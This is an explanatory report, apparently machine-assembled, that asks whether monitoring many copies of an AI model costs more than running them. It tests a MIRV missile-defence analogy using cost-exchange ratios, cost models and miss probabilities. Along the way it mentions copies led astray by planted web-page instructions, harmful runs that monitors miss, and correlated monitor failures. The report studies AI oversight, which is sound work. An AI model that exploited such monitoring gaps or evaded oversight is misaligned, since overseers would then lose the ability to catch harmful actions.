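# Does monitoring many copies of one AI model cost more than running them? The MIRV comparison tested

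## What is the argument that connects missiles to copies of an AI model?

A company that has trained one AI model can run thousands of copies of it at once, each on a different job, and someone has to notice if a copy does something harmful. The MIRV comparison is an argument about the cost of that monitoring. It is named after the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), a Cold War weapon that puts several warheads on one missile and sends each to its own target. Missile defence became a losing investment once the defender had to buy interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming ones, for every warhead. On this argument, anyone who has to monitor every copy of a model is in the same position.

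### One model, many copies

A model is a trained AI system. A very large set of numbers, called its weights, determines how it responds to any input. Training sets the weights. A computer can then load them and run the model, and each running instance is a copy. All copies have the same weights, so two that receive the same input will respond in much the same way, apart from some randomness in how the model generates text.

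The copies differ in their tasks and their contexts. A copy's context is the text it works from, including its instructions, the files it has opened, its earlier reasoning and the results of its actions. Models read and write this text in tokens, each roughly the length of a short word, and companies charge by the token. Information from a copy's run is kept only in its context or in notes it has saved, and other copies don't have it unless someone passes it on. A copy that acts over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a browser, is called an agent.

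The hardware is divided in the same way. Many copies can share one set of weights in a chip's memory, but each copy needs additional memory for its own context. Agents use a lot of this additional memory because they go back over their context at each step. In figures from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen.

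In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) also treated memory as the bottleneck when they estimated how many agents the world could run. They counted each continuously running session of a model as one agent. From projected shipments of memory chips through 2027, they concluded that the hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one.

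Actual runs are smaller, but already large enough to make oversight a practical question. In September 2026 OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they solved it in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI published the proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one agent running nonstop about a century.

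### What a monitor reads

The overseer is whoever is responsible for noticing and stopping bad behaviour by the copies. A monitor reads a copy's transcript, the record of that copy's inputs, reasoning, actions and results, and flags what looks wrong. The monitor can be a person, a simple program that searches for forbidden commands, or another AI model. Some flags are false alarms, and somebody has to spend time on those too.

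Transcripts can be very long. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined a later OpenAI release, a set of papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which the paper very roughly estimates at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. A person reading 250 words a minute would need some 67 hours to get through one million tokens. At $50 an hour, that comes to more than $3,300, so reading the shortest run in the range would cost over three times as much as producing the most expensive one. The reading would cost less if some of the tokens were repeats, which a person could skip. Agents can also work too fast for a person to follow. In October 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents worked through data on millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents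 to study a Parkinson-like disease*, and no human reader could have kept up with them as they worked.

### The argument in five premises

An attacker who already has a missile can put more warheads on it without paying for another missile. A defender who wants to stop them all needs at least one interceptor for each warhead. If an interceptor costs more than an extra warhead, the defender has to spend more than the attacker to keep up, and the gap grows with every warhead added.

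Put a model in place of the missile and its copies in place of the warheads, and the argument runs:

1. Adding a copy is cheap.
2. Each added copy needs its own monitoring.
3. Monitoring a copy costs at least as much as running it.
4. One missed copy can be enough for serious harm.
5. The overseer cannot limit the number of copies.

The overseer therefore loses the spending contest, because each new copy costs the overseer at least as much as it costs whoever runs it, and the overseer cannot limit how many copies are added.

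The case for monitoring each copy separately is that copies differ in context. If one agent in 10,000 opens a web page containing planted malicious instructions, it may go wrong while the others carry on as before, and reading the others' transcripts will not reveal it. Opponents of this view argue that the copies share the same weights. If they also have the same dispositions, studying some of them provides evidence about the rest.

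The premise about the cost of monitoring looks strong if the monitor is a person, as the reading times above suggest, but it could go either way if the monitor is an AI model. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) reports a small engineering test in which a Creator agent writes mathematical descriptions of how materials deform and an Inspector agent checks them against the laws of physics. With Claude Opus 4.7, the Inspector added 58% to the Creator's token count, or 79% when it could use tools. With Kimi K2.5, it added 52% without tools and 229% with them, so the check used more tokens than the work in one of the four set-ups. Every violation the Inspector flagged also sent the Creator back for another round, and counting only what the monitor reads would miss that expense. Still, even the most expensive set-up cost less than a dollar per run. The Inspector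 checked for violations of physics rather than deliberate concealment, so a safety monitor may have to read more or less.

The argument's premise is that a single missed copy can do great damage. If so, the overseer can't save money by watching only a tenth of the copies and accepting the losses from the rest, just as a city can't accept being hit by one warhead in ten. The risk grows with the number of copies. If each copy independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm unnoticed, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. The damage one copy can do depends on its access. An agent that can move money or break into other computers is a greater worry than one that can only draft text. News coverage in 2026 of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, raised this kind of concern about groups of agents.

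The premise about numbers would be most familiar to a missile defender, who has no say in how many warheads the enemy builds. An AI overseer likewise has little control over the number of copies if they are run by a rival or by a stranger who has downloaded the weights. A company that runs its own copies can in principle run fewer, but it may not want to. For example, Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured how much OpenAI's researchers were using these agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. A year of monthly doublings would multiply that use by about 4,000.

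### How cheap is another copy?

Training a model is a single large expense, after which each further copy costs only what it takes to run. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on when organisations replace staff with AI, bases its cost model on this distinction. In simplified form, if a company spends F on training and runs N copies at a cost of c each, the average cost of a copy is F/N + c. F/N shrinks as N grows, but c, the marginal cost, does not. It is also above zero, because it includes integration, maintenance and oversight as well as computing.

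*The Headless Firm* (2026) puts liability into the marginal cost as well. For an agent that carries out an action *a*, the formula is

MC(a) = C_compute(a) + E[r(a) · p(a)],

where p(a) is the chance that the action goes wrong, r(a) is the loss if it does, and E stands for the expected value. For a contract or a financial settlement the second term can be far larger than the first, and cheaper chips do nothing to reduce it. A company with customers and a legal department has to reckon with that term. Somebody who runs copies in order to cause damage does not, so a copy may be cheapest for the people an overseer has most reason to worry about.

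Estimates of how many copies this makes possible have been very high for some years. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a lower figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each able to act independently on unrelated tasks.

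The objection is that copies stop being cheap if each one has to run a long computation to do its work. Models do better on hard tasks when they use more computation, a practice known as inference scaling, but this can be expensive. Ryan Kidd's January 2025 post *Scaling inference* put the cost of a single task in ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at about $3,000 when OpenAI's model o3 ran at full strength. One such task for each of 100 million copies would cost about $300 billion. If the first human-level models are that expensive to run, Karnofsky's army of copies looks much less likely. Toby Ord similarly concluded in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the first human-level models would have less impact if the computation needed to run models rose rapidly.

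One answer is that running many copies in parallel also uses more computation on a problem, so it may differ less than it seems from letting one copy think for a long time. A simpler answer is that prices fall. Kidd estimated that they fall about tenfold a year, and the estimate by Leech and colleagues at least suggests a decline too, since by October 2026 a result on an open problem in mathematics cost less than one of those puzzles had 21 months earlier.

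Part of the disagreement comes from pricing different things. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised one analysis as finding that the cost of a *given* level of performance is dropping faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. But the cost of the *best available* performance is rising rapidly, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which plotted what it took to run the record-holding model on three standard tests. Both can be true. In the paper's example, tokens become ten times cheaper but a further 1% of performance takes a hundred times as many, so a run at the new record costs ten times more. Copies of a model that meets last year's standard can therefore be cheap even when copies of the newest model are not. There may also be too few chips, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens appears to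 be growing much faster than supply.

All this bears more on how many copies there will be than on the cost of monitoring them relative to running them, because a copy that thinks for longer usually leaves a longer transcript. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that adding agents brings steeply diminishing returns on hard problems, and notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher for only 1.6 times as many experiments. But even if the extra copies achieve little, the overseer's job doesn't get much easier, because an agent that contributes almost nothing to a proof can still delete a database.

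### Growth and disadvantage

Monitoring is at a disadvantage if one more copy costs the overseer more than it costs whoever runs it. A monitoring cost that grows with the number of copies is not enough to show this, because that growth compares only the overseer's own costs before and after copies are added.

Suppose a copy costs $100 to run, the bottom of the range for a long mathematical run, and monitoring it costs either $5 or $150. The monitoring prices are invented.

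| Copies | Running them | Monitoring at $5 each | Monitoring at $150 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $5 | $150 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $500 | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,500,000 |

Both monitoring bills grow ten-thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, in proportion to the number of copies. The monitoring overhead, which is spending on monitoring divided by spending on the copies monitored, is 5% for the cheap monitor and 150% for the expensive one, however many copies are running. So when spending on both monitoring and running the copies grows linearly, the defence can still be either cheap or ruinously expensive.

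Missile planners call the relevant comparison the cost-exchange ratio. It is the defender's cost of offsetting an addition to the attacker's arsenal, divided by the attacker's cost of making that addition. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. The AI counterpart is m/r, where m is the cost of monitoring one more copy and r is the cost of running it, and the formula does not include the number of copies. The ratio is 0.05 for the cheap monitor in the table and 1.5 for the expensive one.

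Fixed costs can hide this ratio. If the monitor took $1 million to develop and costs $5 per copy regardless of the number of copies, an overseer with 100 copies would spend about a hundred times as much on monitoring as on running them. With a million copies, running them would cost $100 million and monitoring them would cost $6 million, an overhead of 6%.

Growth in the number of copies decides the outcome by itself only if the cost of monitoring rises faster than the cost of running them. This would happen if the monitor had to compare every copy with every other, since ten thousand copies make about 50 million pairs. If both costs rise in proportion, the outcome depends on the ratio of monitoring cost to running cost (m/r) and on how much each side can spend. A rich overseer can sustain a ratio above 1 for a long time, while a poor one can run out of money even when the ratio is well below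 1.

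## Why did putting several warheads on one missile favour the attacker?

American officials were comparing the cost of missile defence with the cost of missile attack before any country had deployed a MIRV. In 1966 the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptors. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara advised against using it to defend cities from a large Soviet attack, mainly because the Soviet Union could cancel out the defence by adding missiles.

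### A defence the Soviets could outbuild

McNamara estimated the cost of two versions of Nike-X. Both had a thin layer of long-range interceptors covering the whole country. The lighter version added short-range interceptors around the 25 largest cities and needed an investment of $9.9 billion. The heavier one covered 50 cities for $19.4 billion. Going by past experience, he thought the real costs could be 50 to 100% higher. He also expected places with little protection, such as Tampa and Birmingham, to demand more, and guessed that the total would reach about $40 billion over ten years.

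The table gives his estimates of American deaths in a war that the Soviets start in 1976.

| US defence | Investment | Deaths if the Soviets have not responded | Missiles the Soviets add in response | Deaths after that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – | 100 million |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 200 | 90 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 650 | 75 million |

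McNamara thought it "most unrealistic" to assume that the Soviets would not respond. He believed that they, like the Americans, wanted a force that could still devastate the other side after absorbing a first strike, and that they would pay to keep it.

How much the Soviets would have to spend depended on how many Americans they thought they had to be able to kill to deter an American attack. If 22 million was enough, $1 spent on new mobile missiles would offset $4 of American spending on defence. At 44 million the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviets would need to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. These figures compare whole programmes rather than single additions, but they show that the attacker's advantage was largest when only a small part of the attack had to get through. The AI argument depends on an extreme case of this, in which one missed copy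 can do serious harm.

McNamara made the argument publicly in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He announced a $5 billion defence against the few missiles China might have by the mid-1970s but rejected a $40 billion one against the Soviet Union, as Gwertzman (1967) reported in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. He said an enemy could defeat any system then feasible by "simply sending more offensive warheads, or dummy warheads, than there are defensive missiles".

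McNamara also said that his concern was the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", not money (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). A heavy American defence would give the Soviets a strong motive to enlarge their forces until the defence no longer helped, and a Soviet defence would give the Americans the same motive. *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) states that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A defence that stopped four out of every five of these weapons would still let about 440 through.

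### Why the United States built MIRVs

By the time of the speech, the Pentagon had already chosen how to counter a possible Soviet defence. Its budget for the 1967 fiscal year included the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three independently aimed warheads. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon plan for strategic forces, estimated that replacing the oldest Minuteman missiles with two newer types, including the Minuteman III, would cost $2.9 billion over five years. That was less than a third of the price of the lighter Nike-X. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970.

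Getting past defences was only one purpose of putting several warheads on a missile. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, explained that planners devised the MIRV because they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, according to *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 1967 Paul Nitze, then deputy secretary of defense, compared for a congressional committee a missile carrying one ten-megaton warhead with a missile carrying ten 50-kiloton warheads. The ten small warheads had a twentieth of the total explosive power, but they could destroy 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened missile silos and ten times as many airfields. A ten-megaton explosion is far larger than needed to destroy one airfield, and the excess power doesn't help destroy another.

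MIRVs were also cheap. The United States had decided not to increase its number of missiles, and a declassified 1976 document from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, quoted by CSIS, described MIRVs as the "cheapest way to keep up" with military requirements. McNamara gave another reason, telling Life magazine in 1967 that the purpose was to overcome Soviet defences. A later defense secretary, James Schlesinger, testified in 1974 that a hedge against such defences was the only reason the country still needed MIRVs. Planners who wanted MIRVs to cover more targets also got a weapon that was harder to stop. Similarly, companies run many copies of a model because the copies do useful work, and the difficulty of monitoring them all is a side effect.

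### How the ratio changes with the number of warheads

Suppose an attacker adds one missile at a cost of C, including its warheads. It carries m warheads (here m is a number of warheads, not the cost of monitoring). The defender fires n interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor costs c. Offsetting the new missile therefore takes m × n interceptors, which cost m × n × c, and the cost-exchange ratio is

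m·n·c / C.

The number of interceptors per warhead, n, is usually more than one because interceptors miss. The plan for Nike-Zeus, the predecessor of Nike-X, called for three interceptors against each incoming missile.

In an invented example, a missile with one warhead costs 100 units and a missile with ten costs 150. The nine extra warheads therefore add an average of about 5.6 units each to the missile's price. The defender fires two interceptors at every warhead, and each interceptor costs 20 units.

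| Warheads on the missile | Cost of the missile | Cost of the interceptors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 106 | 80 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 111 | 120 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 150 | 400 | 2.67 |

With one warhead per missile, the defender can keep up by spending less than half as much as the attacker. With three, the attacker has the advantage, and with ten, the defender has to spend more than two and a half times as much as the attacker.

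MIRVs raise the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost because the warheads share a rocket, a silo and a crew, while interceptors still have to hit them one by one. If each warhead needed its own rocket, ten one-warhead missiles would cost 1,000 units and the interceptors against them 400, so the ratio would stay at 0.4. Copies of a model similarly share their training cost, but each copy has its own running costs.

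The gap is wider still if the attacker already has a missile with room for another warhead. The attacker then pays 5.6 units and the defender pays 40, a ratio of 7.2.

### The ratio becomes a test

Nitze returned to the subject in 1985 as President Ronald Reagan's adviser on arms control. Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that critics called Star Wars. In a speech in Philadelphia that February, Nitze said that a defence would have to survive an attack on itself and be "cost-effective at the margin". Time magazine explained that the second condition meant new defences must be cheaper to add than new offensive weapons. In this report's terms, the cost-exchange ratio must be below 1.

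Reagan made this official policy in May 1985, in the White House directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*. The directive describes the test as much more than an economic argument, because it was meant to remove the incentive to respond with more missiles. If extra weapons always cost the Soviets more than they cost the Americans to stop, the Soviets would have little reason to build them.

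The test also had a political use. Michael Krepon's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) described it as a way to put deep cuts in nuclear weapons ahead of missile defence. The ambitious systems that opponents of arms control wanted could not meet the criteria, but the criteria were hard to argue against in public because they sounded like common sense.

Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, objected because a new defence has large fixed costs, and he worried that they would sink any first deployment if officials simply compared the price of an interceptor with the price of a warhead. *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council* called this "a limited but legitimate point". The first stage Weinberger's department proposed had 210 satellites with ten interceptors each, and up to 1,000 more interceptors on the ground, for $32 to $60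 billion. That is an average of $10 to $19 million per interceptor, but it includes satellites and sensors that the next interceptor could share, so it overstates the price of adding one.

In McNamara's figures for Nike-X, the cost of each extra interceptor depends on what one counts. The heavier version had 6,200 more short-range interceptors than the lighter one. Each would have cost about $390,000 counting only the interceptors, or $1.5 million if the whole difference in cost between the two versions is divided among them. Most of that difference was for radars. Some of the radars were for the 25 extra cities, and others would have allowed the system to handle a larger attack. Only the radars for handling a larger attack belong in the cost of offsetting more warheads, but the totals do not list them separately.

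Tobey and Steiner still wanted to keep the test, because without it the administration could be accused of encouraging the Soviets to build more missiles. They had settled on "an uneasy compromise" that left specific cost comparisons out of the policy guidance. James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, also worried about a Soviet buildup. In Senate testimony summarised by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, he warned that if the United States built only a partial defence, the Soviets might build up their forces to overwhelm it.

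### The chance that nothing gets through

The worked example assumed two interceptors per warhead. The number a defender needs depends on how reliable the interceptors are and how many warheads the defender can accept getting through. For a city under nuclear attack, the acceptable number may be zero.

Let k be the chance that one interceptor destroys its target. It misses with probability 1 − k. If the shots are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − k)^n, so the chance of stopping one warhead is 1 − (1 − k)^n. To stop all W warheads the defender has to succeed W times in a row, and the chance of that is

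(1 − (1 − k)^n)^W.

With k = 0.8, two interceptors stop a single warhead 96% of the time. With two interceptors per warhead, the chance of stopping every warhead is 66% against ten and under 2% against a hundred. A defender who wants at least a 95% chance of stopping them all needs the following numbers of interceptors.

| Warheads | Interceptors for each | Interceptors in all | Chance that none gets through |
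|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 98% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 | 99% |

From the second row to the last, the number of warheads grows 100-fold and the number of interceptors 175-fold. Interceptors grow faster because more warheads mean more opportunities for a failure, so the defender has to make each failure less likely. They grow only slightly faster because one more interceptor per warhead cuts the chance of missing that warhead to a fifth, so a tenfold larger attack requires only about 1.4 more interceptors per warhead. (The table uses whole numbers because a defender can't fire a fraction of an interceptor.) The total number of interceptors needed against W warheads is roughly proportional to W × log W.

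This makes the cost-exchange ratio worse for the defender as the attack gets bigger. At the invented prices above, the defender needs four interceptors per warhead against a single ten-warhead missile. Those interceptors cost 800 units and the missile costs 150, a ratio of 5.3. If the attacker has a hundred such missiles, the defender needs seven interceptors per warhead and the ratio rises to 9.3.

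The formula assumes that the defender fires everything at once. A defender who can see which warheads survived the first shot needs far fewer interceptors. Against 1,000 warheads, firing one interceptor at each would leave about 200, and firing six more at each survivor would take another 1,200. The defender would then have the same chance of stopping every warhead with about 2,200 interceptors instead of 7,000, plus a small reserve in case more than 200 warheads survive the first shot.

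Nike-X would have worked partly in this way. Its long-range interceptor, Spartan, could reach targets more than 400 nautical miles away, above the atmosphere, and a short-range interceptor, Sprint, would then attack any warheads that got through. But Sprint had a range of only 25 miles, so interceptors in Boston could not protect Chicago. McNamara pointed out that a defender relying on local defence has to divide its interceptors in advance, while the attacker can wait and concentrate on whichever targets it chooses. If every city needs enough interceptors for the worst attack it might face, much of the saving disappears.

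Assuming that shots are independent, by contrast, makes the defence look better than it is. McNamara listed several things that could make many interceptors fail together. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can leave a region that radar cannot penetrate, and a defensive warhead can cause this as easily as an enemy one. The computer programs that controlled the battle had to handle every eventuality, and nobody could test them against a real large attack. If there is a 10% chance that the radars are blocked and every interceptor misses, the defence has at most a 90% chance of stopping everything. Buying more interceptors doesn't raise this limit, because they all depend on the same radars.

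### Decoys

A decoy is an object that looks like a warhead to the defender's sensors but has no bomb inside. If the defender cannot tell decoys from warheads, it has to fire at both, and a missile with m warheads and d decoys has a cost-exchange ratio of (m + d)·n·c / C. If the ten-warhead missile in the example also carries ten decoys, light and cheap enough to leave its price at 150, the ratio doubles from 2.67 to 5.33. Firing at a decoy is the missile defender's equivalent of a false alarm, and the attacker can cause one with each convincing decoy.

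Decoys work best in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path at the same speed as a heavy warhead. Francis Hoeber, a defence consultant, described several variations in the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985). The attacker can heat the balloons so they look like warheads to an infrared sensor, or disguise the warheads as balloons. Pieces of the rocket can also serve as decoys without any special effort.

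Once the objects reach the atmosphere, the air slows the light ones or burns them up, while the warheads keep going. Engineers designed Sprint to climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds so that the defender could wait until this had happened before firing. But waiting limited Sprint to a short range, so each battery could defend only one city.

A decoy that behaves like a warhead in the atmosphere has to be nearly as heavy as one, so the attacker might as well send a real warhead. Hoeber wrote that the US Air Force spent billions in the 1960s without designing a decoy that completely fooled American test radars, and that researchers all but concluded that the best decoy was an armed warhead. This is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because a defender in a war would face unfamiliar decoys, and McNamara expected telling them from warheads to remain "an unresolved issue" however much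 testing the Americans did. The attacker also has less need of decoys if real warheads are cheap, as they are on a MIRV.

### Defending silos instead of cities

To deter an attack, a country needs only enough of its missiles to survive for a convincing retaliation, and it can choose which ones to defend. This makes defending missiles much easier than defending cities.

In *MX Missile Basing and ABM Defenses*, Bracken (1982) gives an example in which the defender hides 200 missiles among 2,000 silos. The attacker doesn't know which silos are occupied, so it sends one of its 2,000 warheads to each. A warhead that arrives has an 80% chance of destroying the silo, so without a defence 40 missiles survive. The defender knows where the missiles are, so it can ignore the warheads heading for empty silos. If each interceptor succeeds 70% of the time, 100 of them raise the number of surviving missiles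 to 96, and 200, one for every occupied silo, raise it to 152.

If the attacker then doubled the attack by adding another 200 missiles with ten warheads each, it would spend about $2.7 billion more on Bracken's estimates. The defender would need roughly 470 more interceptors, costing about $1.5 billion, to keep 152 of its missiles intact. The cost-exchange ratio is just under 0.6, even though every attacking missile carries ten warheads. If all 2,000 silos contained something the defender had to protect to the same standard, it would need ten times as many interceptors, and the ratio would be above 3.

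So MIRVs do not always favour the attacker. They do when the defender has to respond to every warhead, but in Bracken's example nine out of ten warheads are wasted on empty silos. For an overseer of AI copies, the equivalent would be knowing that most copies could do no serious harm and monitoring only the rest.

At Bracken's price of $6 million per silo, the 2,000 silos needed to hide the 200 missiles would cost $12 billion, slightly more than the missiles themselves. Hiding them also fails if the attacker finds out which silos are occupied. The defender has to predict where each warhead will land. It can reasonably expect to do that late in the warhead's flight, but predicting is harder above the atmosphere, especially if the warhead can change course. This approach can't protect cities, because a city can't be hidden or duplicated.

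In 1966 McNamara calculated that a light version of Nike-X, including about $660 million for the extra protection of Minuteman silos, would raise the number of missiles surviving a severe Soviet attack in 1974 from 90 to 280. He was willing to consider it for that purpose, but he rejected a heavy defence of cities. A 1985 congressional study also concluded that defences could protect a substantial fraction of American land-based missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. But the government abandoned the one system it had built to defend Minuteman bases, in North Dakota, because it did too little for its cost.

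### Could defence win on cost?

By the mid-1980s some supporters of SDI thought technology had reversed the ratio even for larger defences. Hoeber conceded that the critics might have been right in the 1960s, but argued that computers, sensors and communications had since become far cheaper, and that a missile defence needs much more of all three than an attack does. Missiles, by contrast, were a mature technology with less room to improve. The cost of a basic computing unit had fallen from about $10 in the late 1950s to two thousandths of a cent, and a $3,000 personal computer could do roughly what a $5 million mainframe had done twenty years earlier.

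McNamara's budgets give this argument some support. In the heavier version of Nike-X, radars made up 72% of the Pentagon's investment and interceptors 28%, so cheaper electronics could have cut the total substantially. They would have lowered the price of interceptors less, and an attacker can force the defender to keep buying those.

Hoeber's own ratios are harder to accept. He estimated that if a defence stopped 90% of warheads, the Soviets would need eight to ten per target to be highly confident of destroying it, and would spend 15 to 20 times as much as the defender. If the defence stopped half, he estimated, they would need about three per target and spend at least six times as much.

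These multiples rise in proportion to the number of attacking warheads, which would be right only if the defender's spending stayed the same. A defender who relies on interceptors has to fire at every warhead, so ten warheads per target require at least ten interceptors. Hoeber's figures imply about two units of Soviet spending for each warhead and one unit of American spending for the whole target. If one unit buys one interceptor, and the defender needs one for each warhead, the attacker spends about twice as much as the defender, not 20 times as much.

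That would still satisfy Nitze's test, but only if an interceptor costs half as much as a warhead. Three years earlier, Bracken had estimated that adding a ten-warhead missile cost about $15 million, or $1.5 million per warhead, while a short-range interceptor cost $3.4 to $3.9 million. At those prices the defender pays more than twice as much as the attacker even if it needs only one interceptor per warhead. Hoeber did underestimate how many warheads the attacker would need. If each has a 10% chance of getting through, ten give only a 65% chance that at least one does, and the attacker needs 22 to reach 90%.

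The defence has a better chance if it doesn't need more interceptors each time the attacker adds warheads. Hoeber hoped for lasers that could fire repeatedly, so that a shot at a decoy would waste very little, and for weapons that could destroy a missile before it released its warheads. Neither existed as a working defence in 1985. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Nitze thought it would take at least ten years to find out whether any system could pass his tests.

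Supporters of missile defence have revived the cost argument in the 2020s because rocket launches have become cheaper and factories can mass-produce satellites. The ratio is below 1 only if the cost of an interceptor, c, is less than C / (m·n). For the ten-warhead missile at 150 units, with two interceptors per warhead, each interceptor would have to cost less than 7.5 units, compared with the 20 in the example.

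An attacker can add warheads more cheaply if the missiles it already owns have room for them, so the defender needs cheaper interceptors to compete. The United States has such room on its Minuteman III missiles, which now carry one warhead each. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020, in a figure cited by CSIS, that adding warheads to American missiles up to the limits of an earlier treaty would have a one-time cost of about $100 million. In the worked example, where an extra warhead adds 5.6 units to the cost of a missile, an interceptor would have to cost less than 2.8 units.

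## How does the cost of monitoring change as copies are added?

In the missile examples, the cost-exchange ratio got worse for the defender as the attack grew, because larger attacks required more interceptors per warhead. Monitoring also costs more as copies are added, but an overseer develops the monitor only once, and reading one more transcript may cost much less than producing it. If so, total spending on monitoring can rise while the monitoring overhead falls.

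### A cost model

Developing and testing a monitor costs B, however many copies it later covers. Reading the transcript of one run costs s. The monitor flags a fraction f of the runs, and a person reviews each flagged run at a cost of h, which adds f·h to the cost of the average run. If there are N copies and each costs r to run, the monitoring overhead is

(B + N·s + N·f·h) / (N·r) = B/(N·r) + (s + f·h)/r.

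Only B/(N·r) depends on the number of copies, N, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The remaining term, (s + f·h)/r, is the AI counterpart of the cost-exchange ratio.

In an invented example, each run uses 2 million tokens at $10 per million, which costs $20. The monitor reads every token at $1 per million, which costs $2 per run. It flags 1% of runs, and a person reviews each flagged run for an hour at $50 an hour, which averages $0.50 per run. Building the monitor costs $100,000.

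| Copies | Running them | Monitoring them | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $102,500 | 512.5% |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $125,000 | 62.5% |
| 100,000 | $2,000,000 | $350,000 | 17.5% |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $2,600,000 | 13% |

As the number of copies grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the cost of monitoring more than triples, but the overhead (monitoring cost as a percentage of running cost) falls to about a thirtieth. The overhead drops below 100% at about 5,700 copies and approaches 12.5% as more are added.

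The two cases differ in the cost of adding one more warhead or copy. In the missile example, adding a warhead to a missile with room for it cost the attacker 5.6 units and the defender 40, a ratio of 7.2. Here, one more copy costs $20 to run and $2.50 to monitor, a ratio of 0.125. Fixed costs don't explain the difference, because missile defence had large ones too, such as the radars of Nike-X.

A budget of $100,000 is probably too low for a monitor that has to withstand determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to defeat an early version, and Anthropic paid them about $95,000, on top of its own spending on staff and computing. If B were $10 million, the overseer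 in the example would need ten million runs to bring the overhead down to 17.5%. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, but a small company would do better to buy an existing monitor.

The result also depends on the monitor's price per token. With 10,000 copies, the overhead passes 100% once the monitor costs more than $4.75 per million tokens. With 100,000 copies the threshold is $9.25, and with a million it is $9.70, close to the $10 that the model itself costs. So the premise that monitoring a copy costs at least as much as running it is roughly true if the monitor is as expensive as the model and reads everything, but false by a wide margin if the monitor's price is a tenth of the model's. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also warn that checking every interaction with a comparably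 capable model could double the cost.

Human review can undo this advantage. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, or 1% of a 2-million-token run. Reading the whole run would take about 100 hours and cost $5,000. Even if only 1% of runs needed a full reading, it would add $50 to the average run, two and a half times what the run costs. A one-hour, $50 review is realistic only if the monitor can direct the reviewer to the right passage.

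The table also assumes that the overseer accepts the same monitor at every scale. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong and the monitor misses a tenth of those. On average, the overseer would miss 0.01 harmful runs among 1,000 copies and one among 100,000. To get back to 0.01 at 100,000 copies, the monitoring could miss only one harmful run in a thousand. Three readings of each run would achieve that if each reading missed a tenth of harmful runs and their mistakes were independent. If each reading also produced its own flags, monitoring would cost $7.50 per run before development costs, and the overhead at 100,000 copies would be 42.5% instead of 17.5%.

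Each further tenfold increase in copies would require another reading and add 12.5 percentage points to the overhead, much as a larger attack requires more interceptors per warhead. But because the readings are cheap, the overhead would not return to 100% until there were about ten billion copies. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the readings are independent. Several readings by the same model may all miss the same thing, in which case paying for more of them does little good.

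### How much text the monitor has to read

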